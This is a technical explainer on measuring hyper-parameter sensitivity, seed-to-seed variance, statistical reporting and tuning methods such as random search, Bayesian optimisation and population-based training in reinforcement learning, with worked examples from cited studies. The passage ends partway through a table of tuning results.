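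Suppose an algorithm with four hyper-parameters scores 0.80 when all four are tuned per task, so the 95% threshold is 0.76. The best single setting across all tasks scores 0.60. Tuning only the most useful hyper-parameter per task raises this to 0.70, and tuning the best pair raises it to 0.77. The effective dimensionality is 2 because at least two hyper-parameters must be tuned to reach the threshold. The 95% threshold is a convention, and at 99% the effective dimensionality would be 3 or 4.

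The performance of some PPO variants levelled off once three hyper-parameters were tuned, while that of others kept rising almost linearly up to all four. One of the DreamerV3 methods needed more tuned hyper-parameters than plain PPO to reach its threshold, and the number tuned also determined which of the two scored higher. A comparison that tunes only the learning rates could therefore rank them differently from one that tunes all the hyper-parameters.

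The best single hyper-parameter to tune was λ for plain PPO and the critic's learning rate for the two DreamerV3 methods. The best pair does not always include the best single hyper-parameter. For the variant with compressed critic targets, the best single choice was the actor's learning rate, but the best pair was λ and the bonus for random actions. A search that added hyper-parameters one at a time, in order of their individual importance, would have missed that pair.

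### What can change the sensitivity score

A sensitivity score depends on the set of tasks used to calculate it. If the example with settings A, B and C had a third task on which every setting scored 1, sensitivity would fall from 0.275 to 0.183, although the algorithm would be no easier to tune for the other two. Adkins and colleagues acknowledge that someone could add easy tasks to make an algorithm look less sensitive. Normalisation partly prevents this, because it magnifies small differences on tasks where all settings do about equally well. When Adkins and colleagues left out each of their five tasks in turn, the scores changed, but the variants mostly kept their positions relative to plain PPO. All five tasks involve simulated moving bodies, so this check provides little evidence about other kinds of task, such as Atari games.

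Measured sensitivity also depends on the grid of settings tested. Suppose a finer grid in the same example includes a setting D that scores 0.85 and 0.9 on the two tasks. The score with per-task tuning stays at 0.925, but D becomes the best single setting with an average of 0.875, so sensitivity falls to 0.05. The percentiles used for normalisation also depend on which algorithms and settings are in the study, so sensitivity scores from different studies are not directly comparable.

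Adkins and colleagues also discarded any setting with which an algorithm diverged (its learning broke down numerically) in more than 10% of runs. For the remaining settings, they averaged only the runs that did not diverge. A setting that diverges in 8% of runs therefore scores the same as one that never diverges, if the other runs are equally good. This makes the results cleaner, but it hides failures that would matter to someone who has to rely on a single run.

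Too few runs would probably make sensitivity look higher than it is. Choosing the best setting for each task favours settings that were lucky on that task, while luck partly cancels out when a setting's scores are averaged over all tasks. The effect should be small with 200 runs per setting but could be large with three or five.

### Comparing algorithms by their best single setting

The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark is a procedure for comparing algorithms when each has to use one setting for all tasks. The published version, *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (2024), has "Tuning" in the benchmark's name instead of "Setting". The procedure has four steps:

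1. Run every setting on every task a few times, for example three.
2. Convert the results to a common scale. The normalised score here is the share of all runs on that task, by any algorithm with any setting, that did worse.
3. For each algorithm, choose the setting with the highest average score across tasks.
4. Run that setting many more times on every task, and report the results of these new runs.

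Patterson and colleagues developed it partly because the usual method, tuning each algorithm separately for each task, often gives wrong results when there are few runs. They ran four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs for every setting, and treated the resulting order of the algorithms on each task as correct. Then they simulated 10,000 papers that tuned per task with fewer runs, by drawing at random from the runs they already had. The table gives the share of simulated papers that put the four algorithms in the wrong order:

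| Task | 3 runs | 10 runs | 30 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

Even with 30 runs per setting, more than a fifth of the simulated papers got the ranking on Acrobot wrong. The benchmark produced the correct overall ranking in all 10,000 simulations, using three runs per setting to choose a setting and 250 runs to evaluate it. It also took less computing time than per-task tuning with ten runs, about 1,760 hours compared with 2,210.

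The two results are not quite comparable, because the benchmark result concerns one overall ranking, averaged over six tasks, while the table concerns the ranking on each task. The benchmark's conclusions about individual tasks were less consistent. An average over six tasks is less noisy than a result on one, but it doesn't help someone who only needs the ranking on a single task, such as Acrobot.

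The benchmark can also reveal failures that per-task tuning hides. DeepQ, a close relative of DQN, looked reliable on all six tasks when it had a separate setting for each. With a single setting for all six, it did worse than random play on Cliff World and Lunar Lander. Patterson and colleagues also measured how much performance each algorithm lost on each task by switching to one setting. Averaged over tasks, this loss is essentially the sensitivity measure of Adkins and colleagues with a different normalisation. The loss was larger for the two algorithms without neural networks, but these had 72 settings to choose from, compared with 48 for DQN and DeepQ, so the difference in grid size may explain part of the gap.

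Choosing the setting on only some of the tasks worked badly. When the simulated experimenters used two randomly chosen tasks and three runs per setting, only about 40% found the correct order for all six.

### Do the same values stay best?

A researcher who moves an algorithm to a new task may want to know which hyper-parameters to retune. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024) introduced a score for each hyper-parameter to help answer this in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*. They rank the hyper-parameter's values from best to worst in each setting, such as each game. Values whose uncertainty intervals overlap get averaged ranks, so that small random differences don't count. For each value, they take the difference between its highest and lowest rank and divide it by the largest possible difference. They then average the results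 over all values. They call this the Tuning Hyperparameter Consistency score, although a high score means that the ranking is inconsistent.

If A, B and C in the earlier example were three values of one hyper-parameter, their ranks would be 1, 2 and 3 on the first task and 3, 2 and 1 on the second. A and C each move two places, which is the maximum, and B does not move, so the score is (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0.67.

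Obando-Ceron and colleagues calculated the score from about 108,000 runs of two agents on 26 Atari games. Both agents, DER and DrQ(ε), are descendants of DQN tuned to learn from only 100,000 actions per game. The experiments trained them with that amount of experience and with about 100 times as much. Rankings mostly carried over from one agent to the other, which is not very surprising because the algorithms are so similar. They mostly did not carry over from the shorter training to the longer, and they were least consistent across games. With the longer training, a batch size of 4 was the best choice for DrQ(ε) in four games and the worst in nearly all the others.

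Because the score uses ranks, it ignores the size of the performance differences. Suppose three hyper-parameter values score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88 on one task and 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90 on another, with enough runs to be sure of the order. The consistency score is again 0.67, but sensitivity as defined by Adkins and colleagues is only 0.01, so retuning would not be worth the time.

The consistency score can also be low when the choice of value matters a lot. Suppose a hyper-parameter has ten values, and the best two score 1.0 and 0.3 on one task but 0.3 and 1.0 on another. The other eight score less than 0.3 and keep their ranks. Only two values change rank, by one place each, so the consistency score is about 0.02. Yet using either of those two values for both tasks lowers the average score by 0.35, compared with choosing the best value for each task.

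The score also depends on the largest change in rank, even if that change is rare. In one of Obando-Ceron and colleagues' examples, a hyper-parameter value that ranks first in three of five games and last in only one makes the maximum contribution of 1.

### How many settings work well

None of these measures gives the chance that a randomly chosen setting will work on a particular task. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) estimated this chance for four methods that learn to reach goals from a fixed set of recorded experience. They sampled 64 combinations of the learning rate and a second hyper-parameter, which controls how strongly the policy favours the most promising recorded actions. For each method, they counted how many combinations came close to the best success rate that any of them achieved. The table shows the results for AntMaze-M, in which a simulated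 four-legged robot walks through a maze, and for Scene, in which a robot arm handles objects.

| Task | Method | Best success rate | Settings reaching 90% of the best | Settings reaching 80% of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze-M | CRL | 83% | 66% | 80% |
| AntMaze-M | QRL | 84% | 59% | 70% |
| AntMaze-M | GCIVL | 74% | 3% | 28% |
| AntMaze-M | GCIQL | 70% | 3% | 5% |
| Scene | GCIQL | 87% | 47% | 66% |
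| Scene | GCIVL | 73% | 41% | 64% |
| Scene | QRL | 22% | 8% | 19% |
| Scene | CRL | 19% | 3% | 25% |

On AntMaze-M, the best success rates of QRL and GCIQL differ by only 14 percentage points, but QRL is far easier to tune. Three random settings from the same ranges have a 93% chance of including one that reaches 90% of QRL's best. For GCIQL the chance is 9%, and it would take 22 settings to raise it to 50%. On Scene, GCIQL has the larger share of good settings, so neither method is easier to tune in general.

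These shares are relative to each method's own best result, so they can be misleading when that result is poor. On Scene, a quarter of CRL's settings reach 80% of its best, but its best is a success rate of only 19%. Counting the settings above a fixed success rate avoids this problem but can give very different results. On AntMaze-M, 83% of GCIQL's settings and 91% of QRL's succeed at least a quarter of the time, although very few of GCIQL's settings come close to its best.

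The share of good settings depends heavily on the range sampled. If learning rates for the two-button agent are drawn evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.001 and 0.3, about 28% of them reach 90% of the best accuracy. Narrowing the range to between 0.03 and 0.3 raises that share to about 69%.

The training procedure also affected the shares. Töpperwien and colleagues divided training into four phases and started every setting in each new phase from a copy of the best agent so far, so even poor settings got a good start. In a check with three runs per setting, 36% of QRL's settings and 5% of GCIQL's reached 90% of the best performance on AntMaze-M with these restarts, compared with 14% and 2% without them. QRL remained easier to tune, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. Its share in the main experiment, with five runs per setting, was 59%.

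### Which measure to use

The measures can rank the same algorithms in different orders. Suppose three algorithms, each with one hyper-parameter that has ten possible values, are tested on two tasks. "Needle" scores 0.9 on both tasks with one value and 0 with the other nine. "Split" scores 0.9 on the first task and 0.2 on the second with five of its values, and those scores are swapped with the other five. "Flat" always scores 0.5.

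| Measure | Needle | Split | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, tuned per task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Average score, best single setting | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity (Adkins and colleagues) | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Consistency score (Obando-Ceron and colleagues) | 0 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Settings reaching 90% of the best on each task | 10% | 50% | 100% |

Needle and Flat do equally well on the sensitivity measure, and Split does worst. Flat has the largest share of good settings and Needle the smallest. The cross-environment benchmark would rank Needle first because it compares algorithms by their best single setting.

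For someone with one task and time for only two or three trials, the most important measures are the share of good settings and the score those settings reach. Split is the better choice for that person because it has at least a 75% chance of reaching 0.9 within two random tries. Needle is the better choice for someone who can run one long search and wants to reuse the result on similar tasks. The consistency score is useful to a researcher who already has a good setting for one task and wants to know what to retune for the next, but only alongside the actual scores, since a change in rank may reflect almost no difference in score.

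## How much of a score is due to the random seed

The two-button agent that starts with both estimates at 0 and never explores gets stuck with the first button that pays, so a few random draws can decide a whole run. Suppose one button pays 70% of the time and the other 30%, the buttons never swap rates, and the agent picks at random until one of them pays. In 70% of runs the better button pays first, and the agent earns about 70 points per 100 presses. In the other 30% the worse button pays first, and the agent earns about 30. The average is 58 points, but no run settles at that level, even though all runs use the same setting.

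In larger agents, the seed also fixes the neural network's initial weights and the order in which it samples stored experiences. Because an agent's actions affect which experiences it collects, after a bad start it may never collect the ones it needs. A bad start usually matters less in supervised learning, where the network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples and later examples can correct it.

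In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) trained PPO and SAC with 100 seeds on each of 59 simulated control tasks. They measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile of runs as a share of the range of possible scores. On 21 tasks where every algorithm they compared made some progress, the gap averaged 29% for PPO and 20% for SAC. In their supervised-learning experiments, it never exceeded 5%.

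### An average that describes no run

Suppose three of ten runs with the same setting reach 100% and the other seven stay at 50%, which is chance level. The mean is 65%, a score none of the runs got. Something similar happened in the puzzle experiments of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, where three of ten runs learned to switch tools when the groups had 64 attempts.

The standard deviation s, roughly the typical distance of a run from the mean, is 24 points in this example. The standard error estimates how far the mean of n runs is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many:

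standard error = s / √n = 24 / √10 = 7.6

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 50% to 80%. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) uses this formula and distinguishes the interval from the standard deviation. The standard deviation describes how much runs differ, while the interval describes how precisely the runs estimate the mean. With 1,000 runs split in the same proportions, the interval would shrink to between 63.6% and 66.4%, and still no run would fall inside it.

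The standard deviation can mislead too. If seven runs reach 100% and three stay at 50%, the mean is 85% and the standard deviation is again 24 points. A band of one standard deviation around the mean runs from 61% to 109%, so it leaves out every failed run and includes impossible scores above 100%. Tanaka and Mahmood found such a case when training PPO to swing up a pendulum. About 30% of the runs failed, and every failed run lay outside the band.

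The bootstrap also gives an interval, but doesn't assume that scores follow a bell curve. A computer draws ten scores at random from the original ten, putting each one back before the next draw, and takes their mean. A sample with four scores of 100% and six of 50%, for example, has a mean of 70%. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these means form the interval. For the original example, with three successes, it again runs from 50% to 80%. The lower end is 50% because 2.8% of the samples contain no success, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) uses the bootstrap because the 1.96 formula can mislead with only ten seeds.

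Neither the standard error nor the bootstrap shows the real uncertainty when a few runs agree by luck. If each run has a 30% chance of success, three runs have a 37% chance of all succeeding or all failing. The standard error is then zero, and every bootstrap sample repeats the same score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) reports that bootstrap intervals from three runs per game were too narrow even when pooled across 26 Atari games, while ten runs per game gave good intervals.

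### What the interquartile mean leaves out

Agarwal and colleagues recommend comparing algorithms across many tasks using the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Suppose 6 of 20 runs reach 100% and 14 stay at 50%. Dropping five scores at each end leaves nine scores of 50% and one of 100%, so the interquartile mean is 55%, compared with an ordinary mean of 65%.

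A few extreme scores can dominate the mean, but not the interquartile mean. On the Atari game James Bond, two algorithms had normalised scores above 50, where 1 is human level. That one game adds at least 0.9 to each algorithm's mean over 55 games. Such outliers don't affect the median either, but it also wouldn't change if an algorithm scored zero on nearly half the games. The interquartile mean uses more of the scores than the median and needs fewer runs to detect an improvement.

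The scores that the interquartile mean discards may include the failures that matter most. If 15 of 20 runs reach 100% and five stay at 50%, the interquartile mean is 100%, and it would still be 100% if those five runs had scored zero. Someone who plans to train a single robot with this setting has a one-in-four chance of a failure that the interquartile mean doesn't show. When the scores come from many tasks, it can leave out entire tasks. With ten runs on each of 26 games, the lowest quarter could include every run on six games. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also recommend plotting the whole distribution of scores.

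For a single task, an experimenter can report how many runs failed, but this number is uncertain too. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) trained each variant of its agents with 50 seeds. When all 50 runs of a variant succeeded, the 95% interval for a new run's chance of success was 92.9% to 100%, so the true failure rate could still be one in 15.

### Conclusions from a handful of runs

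Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018) that seeds alone can produce an apparent difference between algorithms. They trained TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times on the simulated robot HalfCheetah with the same hyper-parameters, changing only the seed. They then split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves looked like results from two different algorithms, and a t-test gave a false positive (t = 9.09, p = 0.0016).

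There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and the groups differ more in some splits than in others. The experiment therefore shows that five runs can mislead, but not how often they do. Henderson and colleagues also noted that some papers averaged fewer than five runs or reported only the best of several.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the problem on a larger scale by training five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games, with about two to three hours of play per game. They then repeatedly drew small samples from these runs to see what a researcher with only a few runs would have concluded. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs and compared median scores. With medians, it took about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. DER, one of the agents in the consistency study of Obando-Ceron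 and colleagues, was probably better than OTR, although the published scores had suggested the opposite.

Running more seeds would not have fixed comparisons between papers that scored their algorithms differently. The paper that introduced the algorithm CURL reported the best evaluation score reached during training, while other papers reported the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored another algorithm, DER, the same way as CURL, it did far better than CURL's published result.

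Conferences now use a checklist to ask authors about error bars, and the version in *Fuz-RL* (2026) includes an instruction to state which source of variability the error bars capture. This is useful because error bars still vary in meaning between papers. *Fuz-RL* shows standard deviations and *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows 99% confidence intervals, both over ten seeds.

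Faster simulators have also made it faster to repeat experiments. In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) found that the confidence intervals on their safety benchmark narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that, so they chose ten. The narrowing slows because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of seeds, so halving an interval takes four times as many runs.

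### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs depends on the standard deviation σ between seeds and the true difference Δ that the experimenter wants to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each side of the comparison needs about

n = 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies this kind of calculation to a standard deviation of about 5 points. A 5-point gain needs 16 seeds per side, a 3-point gain 44 and a 2-point gain 99. Many published gains are about 2 points, and almost nobody trains a language model 99 times.

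A large enough difference between algorithms is obvious even when scores vary a lot between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood found wide variation between runs of both DQN and Rainbow on five Atari games. But averaged over the games, Rainbow's 5th percentile was 49% of the maximum score and DQN's 95th percentile was 28%, so a few runs of each would have been enough to show which algorithm was better.

### Noise from the test

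A trained agent can get a different score each time it is tested, because its actions may be random and the test may contain only a few episodes. *Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) separated this noise from the effect of the training seed. The study trained 60 agents, half with a memory and half without, to find and pick up a red ball in small mazes, then retested each one three times without further training.

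Running both kinds of agent on the same ten or so seeds would be enough to detect a 10-point gap in final success. But many papers report whether an agent "acquired" a task, which here meant staying above a threshold for two tests in a row. A small change in a score near the threshold can flip this yes/no result. Evaluation noise accounted for 76% of the variation in the result, and detecting the same gap would take about 100 seeds.

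Tests of language models can be just as noisy. AIME, an American mathematics competition that is a popular test of reasoning, has 30 questions a year, so each one is worth 3.3 percentage points. A model with a 30% chance of solving each question would score 30% on average, with a standard deviation of 8.4 points. Real models vary less because they nearly always solve some questions and almost never solve others.

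Test noise can also look like an effect of training. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) sorted problems by difficulty according to how often a model solved them in 32 attempts. The sets of problems overlapped by 75% between models trained with different seeds, and by only 80% when the same model was tested twice. Most of the 25% disagreement between training runs was therefore probably noise from the test.

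### Reasoning gains that did not survive retesting

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, retested several models whose developers had reported gains from reinforcement learning. They first tested nine models with 20 random seeds each, without retraining them. Scores varied by up to 15 points on the 2024 AIME. They then compared models under the same conditions and averaged ten tests on each AIME. The table shows four models trained by reinforcement learning from the same starting model:

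| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model (R1-Distill, 1.5 billion parameters) | 28.7% | 22.3% |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3% | 22.7% |
| FastCuRL | 36.3% | 27.0% |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% | 30.3% |

Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement in the Open-RS models, whose developers had reported strong gains. FastCuRL improved on the 2024 questions but not significantly on the 2025 questions, which suggests overfitting to the older test. DeepScaleR improved significantly across the benchmarks.

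Reinforcement learning worked better when it started from models that had not already been trained to reason. One method, Oat-Zero, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on 500 math problems from 64% to 79%.

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran these repeated tests on released models and did not train new ones. The tests therefore show whether a particular trained model is better than its starting point, but not whether another training run by the same method would also improve on it.

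Repeating a biased test does not remove the bias. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found that most had reported much too low a score for the starting models. Possible causes included a poor prompt format, an unsuitable sampling temperature or a limit on answer length. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when tested properly. Some of the reported gains may therefore have come from learning the test's answer format.

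### Repeating the training of language models

Several studies from 2026 repeated the training. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) compared two values of a hyper-parameter, 0 and 0.5. With the first training seed, 0.5 raised a measure of consistent reasoning by 1.8 points (95% interval 1.4 to 2.3), but with the second seed it raised it by only 0.2 points. The interval covered only noise from the test, not the effect of the training seed, which alone moved the measure by 1.3 to 2.8 points.

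Changing the seed can also reverse a ranking on one measure but not on another. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compared GRPO with a variant called Cue-GRPO on AIME problems. With one attempt per problem, Cue-GRPO did better with one of three seeds and worse with the other two. With 256 attempts, of which only one had to be correct, it did better with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points. The seed used for the main experiment happened to favour Cue-GRPO most on both measures.

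Other studies found little variation. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model by two methods, with three seeds each. For both methods, the average score over 14 tests had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points across seeds. Between runs with the same seed, the new method was ahead by 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points, a mean gain of 3.15 with a standard error of 0.35. With only three pairs, the correct multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of 1.96, so the interval runs from about 1.6 to 4.7. Three seeds were enough to show an improvement here because the gain was much larger than the variation between seeds.

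In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), the average score on six mathematics tests varied by less than a point between three GRPO runs, but the score on the 2024 AIME varied by 2.3 points. *DAGent* (2026) reported standard deviations below 1.6 points for its research agents, and its two training methods ranked in the same order with every seed.

The variation may be small partly because all runs of such an experiment start from the same trained model. In the visual-reasoning study, the seed changed only the order of the training data and the sampling of answers. When an agent starts with random weights, the seed also changes those weights, so training can go wrong in more ways.

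Variation between seeds isn't always small. *PRIOR* (2026) trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model with the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the standard deviation over three seeds was 0.19 points for one and 1.08 for the other. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained a model of similar size on programming tasks with five seeds per method. The two main methods scored 20.7% and 22.2%, with 95% intervals about 9 and 14 points wide.

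Results from supervised training of language models can also vary a lot between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model to reason in Greek, repeating the training three times with the same data and hyper-parameters. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. They had already spent weeks building five new training datasets to improve accuracy, and every difference they had been trying to explain was smaller than this 7.7-point range. The usual margin of error for their 1,000-question test, ±3.4 points, doesn't include differences between training runs.

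Three seeds also give only a rough idea of how much runs vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a standard deviation of 0.3 points measured from three runs is compatible with a true value between about 0.16 and 1.9. Rare failures are also easy to miss. If one run in ten collapses, there is a 73% chance that none of the three runs will.

### What more seeds cannot settle

Extra seeds make the estimate of one setting's average performance more precise, and enough of them show how often that setting fails. They give no information about untried settings. In the simplified two-button task, the agent gets 51% of its choices right with a learning rate of 0.001, whatever the seed, and 98% with a learning rate of 0.3, so running more seeds at 0.001 would not show that 0.3 works better.

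Reveron-Fonseca found a similar difference when tuning an agent without memory for the ball-finding task. Average success during training ranged from 12% to 62% across three learning rates, with three seeds each. A random policy scored 16%, slightly more than the worst learning rate, so running more seeds at that rate would have given a more precise estimate of a chance-level score. Settings also mattered more than seeds in the 160,000 runs of *JumpStart Your Policy Learning*.

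Extra seeds can confirm that one agent does better than another, but they can't explain why. In Reveron-Fonseca's first comparison, the agents with memory were 25 points ahead, which looked like evidence that memory helped them search. But episodes had a time limit and faster successes earned more, so it was useful to know how much time had passed. When Reveron-Fonseca gave the elapsed time to an agent of the same size without memory, it came within 3.3 points of the agent with memory.

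Running more seeds can help to choose between settings already tried, but small differences take many runs to detect. Yuan (2026), in *Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation*, trained an agent to choose drug doses in simulated trials. Over five seeds, the agent's final dose was correct 56.1% of the time with one learning rate and 56.8% with another, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points for each. If the true difference is 0.7 points, detecting it would take about 93 seeds per learning rate. Using some of those runs to test a third learning rate might be more useful, although a search that compares many settings on the same few seeds can choose one that did well by chance.

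## Searching for good settings, and how the search can mislead

Many researchers tune by hand. They try a setting, look at the learning curve, change a value or two and try again. This needs no extra code and teaches them something about the algorithm. However, *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Barsce, Palombarini and Martínez, 2018) points out that hand tuning is slow and expensive, depends on expertise and makes results hard to reproduce. Researchers also often don't count their trials, so readers can't judge how much of the best score is due to luck.

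### Grid search and random search

Grid search tries every combination of a few chosen values. Trying three values for each of seven hyper-parameters takes 3⁷ = 2,187 runs at one seed per setting. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, use this figure to show why searches by hand usually cover only two or three hyper-parameters.

Random search draws a new value for every hyper-parameter in each trial. It has an advantage over a grid when only some of the hyper-parameters matter and nobody knows which. Suppose performance depends on the learning rate but not on the batch size. A grid with three values of each takes nine trials and tests only three learning rates, while nine random trials test nine learning rates.

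As in the AntMaze-M example, the number of random trials needed depends on the share of good settings, regardless of how many hyper-parameters the search covers. An experimenter can also stop a random search at any point, whereas a grid search stopped halfway may leave a whole region untested.

Both methods can run all their trials at the same time, because no trial depends on the result of another. But neither uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. After 50 poor scores with high learning rates, random search is as likely as before to draw another high rate.

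### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses the results of finished tuning runs to choose the settings for the next one. Suppose we tune the learning rate of the simplified two-button agent, where one button always gives a reward and the buttons swap roles every 100 trials.

The search starts with a few trials at random or evenly spaced values. For example, an experimenter might try learning rates of 0.001 and 0.03 and get accuracies of 51% and 78%.

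The search then fits a model, usually a Gaussian process, to these results. For every untested setting, the model gives a predicted score μ and a standard deviation σ, which measures the prediction's uncertainty. Near a tested setting, μ is close to the measured score and σ is small, but σ is large far from all tested settings.

An acquisition rule then turns the predictions into a choice. A common rule is to pick the setting with the highest expected improvement, which Barsce and colleagues give as

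EI = (μ − f⁺) Φ(Z) + σ φ(Z), with Z = (μ − f⁺) / σ

Here f⁺ is the best score so far, Φ(Z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below Z, and φ(Z) is the height of the bell curve at Z. The result is the average amount by which the new score would beat f⁺, if a score below f⁺ counts as an improvement of zero. With f⁺ = 78 and some invented predictions, the calculation looks like this:

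| Candidate learning rate | Predicted accuracy μ | Uncertainty σ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 64 | 5 | 0.004 |
| 0.025 | 77 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 75 | 12 | 3.4 |

The search therefore tries 0.3 next, although the predicted accuracy there is only the second highest and is below the best score so far. A learning rate of 0.025 would almost certainly do about as well as 0.03, so there is little to gain from testing it. At 0.3, the agent reaches 98%. The experimenter adds this result to the data, refits the model and repeats the process.

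Another common rule, the upper confidence bound, picks the setting with the highest μ + κσ. A larger κ makes the search explore uncertain regions more. Both rules would choose 0.3 here if κ were 2.576, a value that one of the studies below used.

Most searches stop after a fixed number of trials. In 2022, Makarova and colleagues proposed stopping when the improvement that still seems possible under the search's model is smaller than the noise in the measured scores, because further trials then have little value.

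### The method in Optuna

Optuna, a free tuning program, offers a variant called the tree-structured Parzen estimator. It models which settings are typical of good scores, whereas a Gaussian process predicts the score of a given setting. The Parzen estimator divides the finished trials into a good group, such as the best quarter, and the rest. For each group it estimates a density, which is higher where the group has more trials. It then draws candidates from the good group's density l(x) and picks the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x), where g(x) is the density of the rest. Under the method's assumptions, this candidate also has the highest expected improvement.

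Suppose there are 20 finished trials. Four of the best five had a learning rate between 0.1 and 0.3, and so did three of the other 15, so the ratio for that range is (4/5)/(3/15) = 4. One of the best five and six of the others had a learning rate between 0.01 and 0.03, so the ratio for that range is (1/5)/(6/15) = 0.5. The next trial will probably use a learning rate between 0.1 and 0.3.

The "tree" in the name refers to hyper-parameters that exist only when others take certain values. For example, the size of a network's third layer has no meaning if the network has only two layers. In its basic form, the method treats each hyper-parameter separately, so it can miss a value that is good only in combination with another. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) used an Optuna option that models the hyper-parameters jointly.

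### Stopping weak runs early and changing settings during training

A search can save computation by ending poor trials early. *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* (2025), which trained agents to find ways into computer networks, gave each algorithm 250 Optuna trials of up to 5 million steps. Each trial was evaluated every million steps, and from the second evaluation onwards Optuna could stop a trial that was below the median of earlier trials at the same point, so a poor trial could end after 2 million steps instead of 5 million.

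Hyperband first tries many settings in short runs, each a fraction of the full training length, and continues only the most promising ones. Testing ten settings at a tenth of the full length takes as much computation as one complete run. DEHB, one of the methods that Eimer and colleagues tested, combines Hyperband with an evolutionary algorithm that creates new settings from the better ones found so far.

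Stopping runs early is risky if the best settings improve late. A search that does this would probably discard a two-button setting that stays at 50 points for three quarters of training and then rises to 63.

Population-based training changes hyper-parameters while the agents are learning. It trains a group of agents in parallel, each with its own settings. At intervals, it replaces the worst agents with copies of the best ones and alters some of the settings. The original version altered values at random and needed large groups, often 64 agents or more. A later version, PB2, chooses the new values by Bayesian optimisation and can work with as few as four agents. The search produces a schedule, such as a high learning rate followed by a low one, and anyone repeating the training needs the whole schedule.

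### What Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu found

Later work on tuning in reinforcement learning builds on experiments by Eimer and colleagues. They first varied one hyper-parameter at a time for PPO, DQN and SAC, running five seeds for each value. The tasks were two classic control problems (Pendulum and Acrobot), two small grid worlds and three simulated robots (Ant, Halfcheetah and Humanoid).

Almost every hyper-parameter had a large effect. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases, and median performance dropped by less than 20% in only 13. Even PPO's clip range, which people rarely tune, could determine whether the agent learned to control Ant. But the ranges were wide, with the highest learning rate 20,000 times the lowest. The result therefore shows that a bad value can ruin almost any of these agents, but it is weaker evidence about the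 effect of small changes.

One or two hyper-parameters usually accounted for most of the variation on a task, but these differed between tasks. For PPO, the learning rate mattered most on Acrobot and the clip range on Pendulum. Performance mostly changed gradually from one value to the next, and hyper-parameters rarely interacted in complicated ways. Eimer and colleagues concluded that ordinary search methods should work well in reinforcement learning and recommended tuning as many hyper-parameters as possible.

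They then gave random search, DEHB and PB2 a budget of only ten full training runs each. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-jointed arm in as few steps as possible, random search found PPO settings that needed about 80 steps, whether it searched one, three or eleven hyper-parameters. The best single run from the earlier experiments, which used 125 runs per task, needed 81. The results of random search varied much more on Pendulum. PB2 was unreliable on both tasks. As the number of hyper-parameters grew, its results got worse on Acrobot and better on Pendulum.

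These scores came from the same seeds that the search had used to choose the settings. When Eimer and colleagues ran the chosen settings on new seeds, many did far worse. The table shows the average number of steps on Acrobot, where fewer is better and an episode ends after 500 steps:

| Seeds per trial during tuning | DEHB, tuning seeds | DEHB, new seeds | Random search, tuning seeds | Random search, new seeds |
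|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71 | 341 | 78 | 137 |
| 3 | 76 | 381 | 88 | 99 |
| 5 | 79 | 465 | 89 | 117 |
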